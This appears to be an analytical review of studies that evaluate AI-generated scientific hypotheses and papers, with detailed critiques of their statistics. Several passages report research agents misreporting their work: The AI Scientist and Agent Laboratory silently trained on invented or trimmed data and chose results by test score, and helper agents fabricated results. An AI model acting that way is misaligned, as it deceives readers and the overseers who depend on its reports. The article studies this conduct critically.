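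The experts did better than the program here, and nothing suggests that this proposal was plagiarised. But a reviewer who had never heard of opinion pooling would have been in much the same position as the program. Failing to recognise a source can only make an idea look newer, so adding reviewers with the same training wouldn't help much if none of them knew the source.

Human researchers also reinvent old methods, sometimes without realising it, and blind reviewers will miss some of those cases too. Copying in AI proposals therefore weakens the comparison between AI and human ideas only if it is more common than in human proposals judged in the same way.

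### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

Agarwal and colleagues tried to avoid subjective ratings by giving their agent, AutoDiscovery, a target that software can calculate. The agent receives a dataset but no research question, so it has to choose what to investigate. It looks for results that change a language model's estimate of how likely a hypothesis is to be true. The team chose this target partly because earlier research had found that improbable combinations of ideas predict scientific impact well.

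To estimate the model's belief, the system asks it many times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the experimental results and then with them. Suppose it asks n times on each occasion and the model answers "true" k times before the results and j times after. The system represents the belief as a beta distribution, a curve over all the possible probabilities that the hypothesis is true:

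before: Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

after: Beta(1 + k + j, 1 + (n − k) + (n − j))

The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b). Suppose the model is sampled ten times before seeing the results and ten times afterwards, and answers "true" 8 times before and once after. The first distribution is Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 9/12 = 0.75. The second is Beta(10, 12), with a mean of 10/22, or about 0.45. The model first rated the hypothesis as likely to be true, then as slightly more likely to be false.

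Bayesian surprise measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier belief to the later one,

surprise = ∫ after(θ) × ln[after(θ) / before(θ)] dθ,

where θ is the probability that the hypothesis is true. The value is 0 if the belief doesn't change, and about 2.4 in this example. Agarwal and colleagues count a result as a surprise only if the mean also crosses 0.5, as it does here.

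The later distribution includes the earlier answers, which makes the test fairly strict. If the model had still answered "true" three times after seeing the results, the mean would have been 12/22, or about 0.55, and the result would not have counted. In a February 2026 update to the paper, Agarwal and colleagues show why they keep the earlier answers. GPT-4o's mean belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan was 0.96. When they gave it 25 facts in favour and 25 against and then asked it directly, its belief fell to 0.51, as if it had held no earlier belief. The formula gave 0.74, which is more sensible after evenly balanced evidence.

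In an odd exception to the rule, any result that moves the mean counts as a surprise if the model starts at exactly 0.5, even though there was no expectation to overturn.

AutoDiscovery uses these surprises to decide where to look next. It arranges hypotheses in a tree, in which each new one builds on the experiments above it, and gives every branch a score:

surprises in the branch / visits to it + C × √(2 ln(visits to its parent) / visits to it)

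The first term favours branches that have already produced surprises. The second favours branches that the system has rarely tried. The constant C sets the balance between the two terms. With a budget of 500 hypotheses per dataset, this method found 5 to 29% more results that surprised the model than other search strategies did.

### Whether the results surprised people

A result that surprises GPT-4o may be obvious to a person, so Agarwal and colleagues also collected human ratings. They ran the same search with four rewards. One was Bayesian surprise, and the other three were the model's direct answers to whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. They pooled 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets, and three people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical or scientific field rated each one.

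| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interest (0 to 1) | Usefulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model's direct rating of surprise | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model's direct rating of interest | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model's direct rating of usefulness | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

In the first column, asking a model whether a hypothesis is surprising worked worst of all. Comparing its beliefs before and after the results worked well, and far better than asking directly. The 95% confidence interval for the 67% figure runs from 63% to 71%, which implies a sample of a little over 500 hypotheses.

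However, the questions in the paper's appendix don't include one about surprise. Raters used sliders to show how much they believed each hypothesis, whether knowing the answer would be useful to them or to science, and whether the hypothesis was interesting. The survey description doesn't mention showing raters the results. Agarwal and colleagues probably counted a hypothesis as surprising when the data contradicted what raters tended to believe, but they don't say so.

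If "surprising" means that people guessed wrong, someone guessing at random would be surprised half the time. That makes 67% less impressive, and 11% looks like a sign that the hypotheses were very easy to predict. The result would mainly show that people and GPT-4o have similar expectations, so data that contradict the model's expectations usually contradict people's too. That is useful for a search system, but it is a weaker claim than that scientists found two-thirds of the discoveries surprising.

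An incorrect result can also contradict people's expectations, so a search for surprises will tend to collect any mistakes in the experiments. Annotators approved about 98% of AutoDiscovery's experiments, but they had also written the paper. The surprises were more often cases where the model expected a relationship that the data didn't support, and a small dataset can easily fail to show a relationship that exists.

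The raters may also have known less than the paper's term "domain experts" suggests. Agarwal and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and required a degree in mathematics, computing, engineering or natural science, but AutoDiscovery's datasets also cover economics and behavioural science. Each survey had 20 hypotheses and took a median of 20 minutes. Self-rated expertise seems to have made no difference, since people who said they were very familiar with a dataset found 62% of AutoDiscovery's results surprising, compared with 64% for those with little familiarity.

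The overall figure of 67% is higher than that of any of the three familiarity groups (64%, 66% and 62%), which is impossible for an ordinary average of the same ratings. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, but it is small compared with the gap between the four searches.

Agreement between raters on surprise was 0.61 in the low-familiarity group, 0.51 in the middle group and 0.71 in the high-familiarity group, much higher than for novelty. The paper doesn't name the statistic, though it uses Gwet's AC1 for its other agreement figures. If each search supplied a quarter of the hypotheses, people found about 28% of the pool surprising. If the statistic is also AC1, values of 0.51 to 0.71 would then correspond to raw agreement of about 71 to 83% and a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.6.

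The pool also makes agreement easier because it mixed hypotheses that most people found surprising with a larger number that hardly anyone did. Raters can agree on such obvious differences without agreeing about which of AutoDiscovery's own results are the most surprising. Judging belief is also a narrower task than judging novelty, because a rater only has to say whether something is probably true and doesn't need to know whether anyone has published it.

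A surprising result may also not be new. It can surprise a survey participant even though specialists have known it for years, and many of AutoDiscovery's datasets came with published papers. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that surprising a model is only a proxy for novelty to people, and they suggest adding information from the literature. In the 2026 update, they replaced the yes-or-no count with a continuous score because many informative hypotheses fell close to the threshold. The human ratings apply to the original version.

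### Whether interest has a clear meaning

Average interest ratings varied only from 0.73 to 0.76 across the four searches, and usefulness ratings from 0.78 to 0.80. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness both lack a clear meaning, and that automatic measures of them are probably not useful for guiding a search.

These averages don't establish the conclusion, though it may be right. The four searches could have the same average interest rating even if raters agreed perfectly on how interesting each hypothesis was. If interest had no shared meaning, the three people who rated each hypothesis would give unrelated ratings. Agarwal and colleagues had the data to test this, but they report no agreement figure for interest or usefulness.

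The ratings may also be flat because all the hypotheses came from the same four datasets, and a person who finds a dataset interesting may say the same about most questions about it. Or the raters may have been generous, as people tend to be when asked whether something is interesting. If everybody gives nearly everything about 0.75, the ratings can't separate good hypotheses from bad ones, however raters interpret "interesting".

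The survey's wording probably matters too. Participants judged whether a hypothesis was interesting, apparently without learning whether it was true. Many people find the question of whether moderate drinkers live longer interesting before they know the answer, and an unexpected answer might make it more so, but a survey that leaves out the answer can't measure this. The usefulness questions had the same limitation by design, since participants judged whether it would help to know if the hypothesis was true, whichever way the answer turned out.

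In these ratings, people found predictable hypotheses just as interesting as ones that contradicted their expectations. Searching for surprises therefore won't necessarily produce more hypotheses that people find interesting, and an agent that asks a model for interesting hypotheses will mostly return predictable ones.

### Scientists rate ideas about their own papers

Whereas the raters for AutoDiscovery often knew little about the data, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) consulted the people who knew the most in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and used a language model to extract each paper's central puzzle, background and hypotheses. They then gave 26 language models only the puzzle and background and asked for new hypotheses.

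In one example, the puzzle is why small loans to groups whose members are liable for each other have higher repayment rates than loans to similar individuals. The author's hypothesis was that members watch each other and put pressure on anyone who might default. A model that had never seen this hypothesis might propose the same thing, or might suggest instead that reliable borrowers choose each other as partners.

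Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 authors, and 6,749 (6%) took part. Each received five AI hypotheses about their own paper, chosen to be as different as possible. They rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on its novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and on their own willingness to adopt it. After removing unusable answers, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. The participants resembled the people who didn't respond in age, publications, citations and previous use of AI, although those with strong opinions about AI may still have been more likely to answer.

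The survey defined novelty narrowly. Authors rated how much a hypothesis added to the puzzle and background that the model had received, so a hypothesis could score highly even if someone had published it years earlier, as long as it wasn't in that material.

The researchers also used software to measure how similar each AI hypothesis was to the author's own, on a scale from about 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. Their estimates imply the following differences between two hypotheses when one scores 0.1 higher on similarity.

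| Rating (scale of 1 to 9) | Difference (derived) |
|---|---|
| Probability of being true | +0.34 |
| Feasibility | +0.23 |
| Novelty | −0.32 |
| Willingness to adopt, with the other ratings held equal | +0.13 |

Bao and colleagues describe this as a preference for ideas that resemble one's own, but the authors' knowledge could explain part of it. They had usually just spent months testing their hypothesis, and if the data supported it, they had good reason to think a similar one was true. A similar hypothesis would also add little to what they already knew. The last row is better evidence of bias, because the authors were more willing to adopt a familiar idea even when they rated it no more probable, feasible or novel than another. But familiar ideas have practical advantages that the other three ratings don't cover, such as using equipment the authors already own.

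Of the three qualities, probability mattered most to scientists deciding whether to adopt an idea. When an author rated a hypothesis one point higher on probability, their willingness to adopt it was 0.31 points higher, compared with 0.13 points for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. All the factors together explained about 40% of the variation in willingness to adopt.

This matters for studies that treat expert approval as a measure of scientific value. Training an agent to produce hypotheses that scientists say they would adopt would mostly reward safe ones close to existing work. Scientists' willingness to adopt a hypothesis is therefore a poor test of whether an agent can produce something new. It may still be a reasonable way to choose projects when experiments are expensive, and the emphasis on probability was strongest in biology and medicine.

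Scientists who were cited more often were somewhat less willing to adopt AI ideas, but they didn't rate the ideas' quality significantly lower. The difference between the least and most cited was only 0.16 points overall and about 0.5 points in social science. Scientists' attitudes to AI therefore seem to affect their ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability less than their answers about adoption.

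The survey's many ratings make its averages precise, but it can't measure how often specialists would agree on an individual hypothesis, because each author rated hypotheses about their own paper and nobody else rated the same ones. The design also makes fields hard to compare. Social scientists gave AI hypotheses the lowest scores on all three qualities, and Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worse in fields with competing interpretations. But social scientists could also be stricter raters, and the survey can't separate the two explanations because none of them rated hypotheses from biology.

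As a substitute, Bao and colleagues measured the consistency of review scores for 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. They paired papers from the same conference, ranked each pair using one reviewer's score for each paper, and checked whether the scores from another reviewer of each paper gave the same order. The orders matched 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Bao and colleagues treat this figure as a lower bound because the scores for the two papers came from different people, and two reviewers who had each scored both papers would probably agree more often. The figure is a useful reference point, but conference reviewers score finished papers, mostly written by strangers, and may agree more or less than two specialists would about a one-sentence hypothesis.

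### Two experts who agreed about originality

One small study found far better agreement. Kargupta and colleagues trained an agent called AI Night-Scientist to write research proposals from only the title of a US National Science Foundation grant. Two researchers, one with more than 5 years of experience in related fields and one with more than 15, compared the same 15 pairs of proposals and chose the more original one in each pair, with ties allowed. They agreed on 13 pairs (86.7%), for a kappa of 0.77. On which proposal would have more impact, they agreed on 12 of 15, for a kappa of 0.63.

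Comparing two proposals may well be easier than scoring one. A reviewer who gives a proposal 6 out of 10 has to decide what a 6 means, and two reviewers who have the same opinion of a proposal can still give it different scores. A direct comparison removes that source of disagreement.

The format alone probably doesn't explain the result, though. The novelty scores from the 2024 study can be turned into comparisons by asking how often two reviewers would put two ideas in the same order. If the scores follow a bell curve and two reviewers' scores correlate at r, the answer is

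½ + arcsin(r)/π.

With r = 0.258, this gives about 58%, close to the 61.0% for conference review scores. Reaching 86.7% would take a correlation of about 0.9. Either experts are much more consistent when they compare proposals directly, or these pairs were much easier to tell apart.

Fifteen pairs are too few to show how consistent the experts were. The 95% interval for their raw agreement runs from about 62 to 96%, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.3 to 0.9. One more disagreement would have lowered kappa from 0.77 to about 0.65. The two experts probably weren't guessing, but we can't conclude from this result that they agreed much more than ordinary conference reviewers do, or tell how consistent two other experts would have been.

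The pairs also seem to have been easy to judge. Each contained a proposal from one of three systems and a reference proposal for the same grant. The original grant proposals are not public, so Kargupta and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write the references from the grant records and the papers the projects had probably produced. The references therefore drew on research that had already succeeded, while the systems' proposals started from a title.

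Two of the three systems were ordinary language models. When these models wrote proposals directly from the title, an automatic judge preferred them to the references only about 3% and 12% of the time. AI Night-Scientist won 56% of its comparisons, so only its pairs were close. If each system supplied five of the fifteen shared pairs, and the experts agreed on all ten lopsided pairs, they would have needed to agree on only three of the five close ones to reach 13 out of 15.

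## Expert review of whole papers written by AI

A whole paper gives experts more to judge than a single statement or proposal, and conferences and journals already have a procedure for judging it. Researchers have used three designs to get expert verdicts on papers written by AI:

- In blind peer review, developers submit papers to a real conference, whose reviewers don't know which ones an AI wrote. This can show whether an AI's paper is able to pass the test that human papers face.
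- In an expert panel, researchers recruit specialists to score papers from several systems on the same form. This can show which system writes better papers and how far the specialists agree.
- In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade the result. This can show whether the agent made progress on a hard question, in the opinion of people who know it very well.

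### One paper in three passes at a workshop

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, an agent developed by the company Sakana AI and several universities. Given a broad topic in machine learning, the agent proposes ideas, discards those too close to published work, writes and runs the code, and writes a conference paper on the results. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of the agent's papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were written by AI, but not which ones.

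One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, where 6 is a weak accept and 7 an accept. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the best paper, but the team withdrew it because it had decided in advance to withdraw all three.

To choose these papers, the team picked the most promising outputs at each stage, then checked that the idea suited the workshop, that the code implemented it correctly and ran without errors, and that the formatting was right. Nobody edited the text or the experiments. Lu and colleagues argue that without any filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others and at a greater total cost.

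That is a good defence of the claim that the system can write a paper that passes review, but it doesn't show how often the system does so, because the reviewers saw only papers that people had selected. The check on the code probably mattered most, because Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations among the system's common faults, and many of these would be hard for a reviewer to detect from the paper alone.

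The workshop was also much easier to get into than the main conference, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32%. If each of the three papers had had a 70% chance, one or none would have been accepted about 22% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a system whose papers are as good as typical workshop submissions, and also with a much weaker system. The workshop's theme probably helped, because it called for interesting negative results and the accepted paper reported one. When members of the team reviewed the three papers, they considered one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

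Another agent, Zochi, passed a stricter review in 2025, when the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted its paper. Kirgis and colleagues note that humans helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees.

Kirgis and colleagues also criticise blind review as a way of testing AI. Generating a paper is cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. Lu and colleagues avoided this by submitting to a single venue and reporting the outcomes of all three submissions. The randomness of peer review makes the problem worse when developers are less careful. A paper with a 20% chance of acceptance at each conference has a 67% chance of being accepted at least once in five independent attempts.

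### Faults that readers of the paper can't see

Reviewers can also miss faults in the work behind a paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for such faults in the work of two agents, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They had the agents classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, a task they invented so that neither agent could have seen it before. In one experiment, they secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. Even a perfect method should then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score means something has gone wrong.

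The AI Scientist reported scores of 97 to 100% in four of 20 runs. It had not trained on the test data, which the researchers were checking for. But in these four runs and one other, it had used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, and the papers sometimes did not mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and did not disclose it in either paper.

A second experiment tested how the agents choose which result to write up. Machine-learning researchers are supposed to develop a method using training and validation data and keep a separate test set for one final measurement. If they try many methods and pick the one with the best test score, part of its lead will be due to luck. Luo and colleagues gave each agent's selection step five finished attempts. They then reversed the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training and validation results had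 the worst test score, and vice versa.

| Attempt selected (200 trials each) | AI Scientist, original scores | AI Scientist, reversed | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Unbiased selection would have produced the same choices both times. Instead, both agents shifted their choices towards the attempts with high test scores, and The AI Scientist did this much more often.

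Nihar Shah later described the findings more bluntly in a conference talk. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Shah said the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected, and ran an experiment several times but reported only the best outcome. The paper by Luo and colleagues supports a narrower claim. The agents made real calculations, but sometimes on data they had invented or cut down without disclosing it. Where Agent Laboratory's logs recorded a reason for using such data, it was to make training or prototyping faster. The agents' selection step also favoured high test scores, but Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the agents deliberately picked flattering measures of success. These papers would mislead a reader whatever the cause, but the experiments don't show that the agents intended to deceive.

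Developers of both systems accept that people need to check the output. NDTV quotes Samuel Schmidgall, a co-developer of Agent Laboratory, calling the core findings "worth taking seriously". Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind The AI Scientist, said the team doesn't advocate publishing such papers as they are.

To find out whether the faults show in a finished paper, Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor 200 projects for each of four types of fault. Half of the projects had the fault. When the auditor saw only the paper, it was right 51.4% of the time, hardly better than chance. Adding the agent's logs and code raised its accuracy to 74.0%, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

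No human readers took this test, and experts might have done better than the auditor. However, the papers may have contained no evidence of one type of fault, training on test data. The researchers created examples of it by altering the code and logs of existing projects, which leaves no trace in a paper unless somebody rewrites it. Real cases can also leave no trace in the paper. The results therefore support the researchers' recommendation that journals and conferences require the logs and code of AI-written papers.

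*CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of the same name that ran hundreds of experiments and returned 19 claimed discoveries. The evaluation went beyond reading papers and included conference-style review by outsiders, a review of the code and attempts at replication. Six of the 19 claims (32%) counted as at least minimally sound and a small step beyond earlier work, though the 95% interval is wide, from about 15 to 54%. Because the total number of claims is known, this figure is a better guide to reliability than one success among a few selected papers.

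### Fifteen experts compare four systems

Expert panels are less realistic than a conference, but they produce more ratings. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (Kim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested CoDaS, an agent that searches data from smartwatches and phones for signals linked to illness. Fifteen experts in medicine, data science and related fields assessed papers that CoDaS and three other AI systems had written about the same three datasets. All the papers had the same layout, and the experts didn't know which system had written which. In each of 21 sessions, an expert rated three papers, one each from CoDaS, Biomni and Google's Data Science Agent. In each of 13 other sessions, an expert rated one paper from Google's AI co-scientist, which brought the total to 76 assessments.

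| System | Mean score (1 to 5) | Accept | Minor revision | Major revision | Reject | Share of the paper experts would keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDaS | 3.74 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 56.9% |
| Data Science Agent | 2.12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 24.5% |
| AI co-scientist | 2.04 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 30.4% |
| Biomni | 1.63 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 18.8% |

Kim, Rahman and colleagues emphasise that CoDaS avoided rejection in 86% of its 21 assessments, including eight where the experts recommended major revisions. The experts recommended outright acceptance in only two assessments (10%), and acceptance or minor revision in ten (48%).

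CoDaS clearly won, but its developers, mostly at Google, also chose the competitors, designed the form and ran the study. They describe AI co-scientist as a general system for scientific reasoning, and say the Data Science Agent runs a fixed series of analysis steps without consulting the literature. One expert dismissed AI co-scientist's output as "just suggestions of ideas". Hiding the systems' names prevents favouritism in the ratings but doesn't make the comparison fair. The experts also had no human-written papers to rate, so the scores don't show how CoDaS compares with a scientist.

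The 76 assessments are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the significance tests treat several assessments of one paper as if they were of separate papers. If each system wrote one paper per dataset, the experts read only 12 different papers, three of them by CoDaS.

Agreement looks poor or excellent depending on the statistic. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44, below the usual minimum of 0.67, while the intraclass correlation was 0.89. Kim, Rahman and colleagues explain that some experts were stricter than others but that they agreed on which systems were better. This is only part of the reason. Their intraclass correlation describes the average of all the experts' ratings, not a single rating. If the average of k ratings has reliability R, the reliability of one rating is

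r = R / (k − (k − 1)R).

The 21 sessions covered three datasets, or about seven per dataset. If the average of seven experts' scores has a reliability of 0.888, a single expert's score has a reliability of about 0.53, which is not far above alpha. A single expert's score was therefore a rough guide to these papers, much less reliable than the panel's average.

Much of this agreement also comes from the large differences between systems. According to one expert, Biomni's output reported strong findings while its tables were empty, a flaw that anyone could reject without special expertise. The experts were much more divided about CoDaS, with recommendations ranging from acceptance to rejection and the share of a paper they would keep ranging from 5 to 95%. A journal editor can therefore infer little from high agreement across all four systems about whether two experts would agree on a CoDaS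 paper.

Kim, Rahman and colleagues also asked 12 clinicians to rate 17 individual findings. On average, the clinicians gave the findings 3.69 out of 5 for validity, but only 2.37 for adding something to the measures that doctors already use. One finding was that people whose sleep varied more in length had more severe symptoms of depression. Eleven clinicians rated its validity at 4 or 5. The twelfth gave it 1 because the depression questionnaire includes a question about sleep, which could create part of the link. The developers acknowledge this overlap in their paper. Studies that report only averages, such as the 4.17 for this finding, can leave out the most useful criticism.

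### When experts disagree by more than the effect

CoDaS scored 1.6 to 2.1 points higher than its rivals on a five-point scale, a gap large enough to detect even when experts disagree a good deal. The lung cancer study, *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, tried to detect a much smaller difference. Its experts rated research plans and analyses, not finished papers, but disagreement also makes small differences hard to detect when panels rate papers.

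Six language models had to design and carry out a search for genes that predict whether lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. They worked either alone or as agents with a package of instructions and tools for medical research. Everyone who wrote the study works for AIPOCH, the company behind the package. Two experts rated all 21 outputs on a seven-point scale without knowing which setup produced each one. The 12 outputs made with the package averaged 5.50, and the nine made without it averaged 5.11. This 0.39-point difference was smaller than the experts' average disagreement of 0.67 points.

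A study that averages over enough outputs can still detect an effect much smaller than the usual gap between two experts. At the published effect size, about 30 outputs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With only nine outputs of one kind and 12 of the other, the 95% interval ran from −0.04 to 0.90, so the package might do nothing or might add almost a full point.

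The intraclass correlation for overall quality was −0.15, so someone choosing between two of these outputs would learn almost nothing from a single rating. A larger sample would not make the individual scores more informative. The results for individual models are no more reliable. The package appeared to raise GPT-5.4's score by 1.25 points, based on four outputs, and lower Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 0.25, based on three.

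The choice of raters also matters. Reviewers without specialist knowledge scored Kimi K2.6's outputs 1.68 points higher when the model had the package, while the experts saw no difference. The researchers suggest that the package may have made the work more readable and better organised without resolving the experts' concerns about evidence and validation. If so, a larger panel of non-specialists would have measured the improvement in presentation more precisely but still missed those concerns.

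### Researchers grade an agent's attempt at their own question

Kirgis and colleagues developed shadow evaluation because they thought blind reviewers often lack the time and expertise to judge whether an AI's finding is correct, new and useful. They took research questions from two papers that scientists had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers or remember them from training.

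The first paper, Personas, investigated whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's internal weights. The second, TabPFN, is named after a model that makes predictions from tables of data. It investigated how to detect when such a model becomes less accurate because new data differ from the old.

For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits, separate computing credits and full web access. The original authors helped set these budgets at a level they thought sufficient. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version using a NeurIPS-style form.

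| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The reviews give examples of conclusions that Kirgis and colleagues say did not follow from the evidence. In the TabPFN run, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't beat simpler methods, and concluded that no internal signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In the Personas run, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. The reviewer, David Africa, called this measure weak and potentially circular.

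Both reviewers were also impressed by the literature review and thought the agent's first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. They considered a few minor findings relevant. The agents did nearly all the engineering by themselves, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People repaired a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, so the papers were not the agents' unaided first attempts.

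From the agents' logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five causes of failure:

- Poor judgement about what makes research publishable. The agents relied on small, handmade or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
- Uncreative responses to flaws in the research design. When AI reviewers criticised the basic approach, the agents added caveats or narrowed their claims.
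- Ineffective backtracking. The TabPFN agent ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, though it had more than 100 hours left.
- Poor awareness of resources. Both agents spent less than half of their model credits, and one declared the project complete seven hours early, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
- Instruction drift, meaning that the agents gradually stopped following their instructions. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.

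To check whether the model or the software around it was responsible, the team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This agent found and used a real dataset in which the data had shifted to a new distribution, which was an improvement because the shifts in the first run were almost entirely artificial. Otherwise it failed in much the same way, with experiments too small to settle the question and no new contribution. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

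The repeat makes it less likely that one model or one piece of software caused the failures, but it is weaker evidence than the main runs because the original authors' published reviews cover only the two main papers. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. They plan further tests with newer models.

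Kirgis and colleagues also found less misconduct in the logs than Luo and colleagues had found, and saw no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a paper more convincing. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. It had instructions to double-check their work, so the difference may be due to good supervision as much as to a more honest model.

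### Graders who have their own answer

The graders in shadow evaluation aren't blind, which could bias their reviews. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months developing their own answers to the same questions. Africa's review gives some reason for concern. In a side note marked as unsuitable for a real review, Africa writes that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which is not a fault in an independent answer to the same question. The graders were also co-authors of the study, and its lead researchers disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence.

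Kirgis and colleagues agree that the lack of blinding is not ideal. They reply that the papers were unambiguously poor, and that people who have worked on a question for months can judge progress on it better than a blind reviewer with a few hours. They invite other experts to check the verdicts, but are withholding one of the two AI papers for now because the original work it is based on is still unpublished.

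The details of the reviews mostly support this reply. Both AI papers exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, which is enough for rejection without review. Nguyen agreed from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work, but objected to the sweeping conclusion it drew from them. A grader who wanted the agent to be wrong would have been less likely to concede the first point. Africa gave the other paper 3 out of 4 for originality, even though its approach differed from the original authors' approach.

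The team also had some evidence from AI reviewers that knew nothing about the original papers. One saw only the agent's PDF. It never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the human graders. But it reviewed no good papers, so a program that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. It was also milder than the humans, mostly recommending a weak reject. A different AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

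Bias therefore probably didn't cause the rejections, but it could have lowered the scores. Each paper had only one grader, so we can't tell how much another expert's scores would have differed. In a stronger test, outside researchers would get the same question and the same six days, and the original authors would grade the human and AI papers without knowing which was which. The authors would still prefer a particular answer, but that preference would count against the human papers as well as the AI ones.

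## Disputes over announced AI discoveries

Most people learn of an AI discovery when a company announces it and outside experts respond in interviews and posts. The scientists who graded papers on their own research questions, by contrast, filled in a form and explained their scores. Experts responding to an announcement may doubt that the finding is true, that it is new, or that it means what the company suggests. In a dispute over priority, both sides can agree on the facts and argue about who knew them first. Establishing who came first doesn't help settle a dispute over what the facts mean.

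### A pattern beside a viral gene

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) reported the first result from the company's new biology group. Claude agents examined jumbo phages, which are unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, and looked at their gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Close to this gene they found a row of repeated DNA sequences, called an array, and a second gene whose protein has no known function. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The array resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

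The agents started with five examples of reverse transcriptases, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). They were asked to find new systems built around such enzymes, particularly ones with undescribed partner genes. About 950 agents running on Claude Mythos 5 searched 1.94 billion clusters of similar proteins for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidates and shortlisted 20.

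According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, the instructions didn't mention repeats. One agent sent another to examine the DNA just ahead of an unusual group of these genes. The second agent read the DNA directly as a string of letters, noticed the repeats and called the region "spectacular" in its log. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared them with known systems and wrote a report for the human scientists.

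*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical paper from Anthropic by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, treats noticing an unexpected feature as the most important step. Ordinary search programs sort sequences by features chosen in advance, so they miss unusual ones that nobody thought to list. A human expert can spot them but can't read billions of sequences.

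The announcement combined several claims with very different support.

| Claim | Main evidence | What outside experts disputed |
|---|---|---|
| An array and a partner gene accompany the enzyme | DNA sequences | Nothing |
| The array produces distinct short RNAs | RNA measurements | Nothing |
| Nobody had noticed this before | Searches of published work | Novelty |
| Claude found it with little human help | Logs of the agents' work | Autonomy |
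| It may be a new way to edit genes | Resemblance to known systems | Meaning |

Some of the RNA evidence comes from data that other researchers published in 2022 on bacteria infected by a jumbo phage. Fifteen minutes after infection, the array's short RNAs made up as much as 8% of all the RNA copied from the phage's DNA. The array is therefore clearly active, whatever its function.

### Whether ART could edit genes

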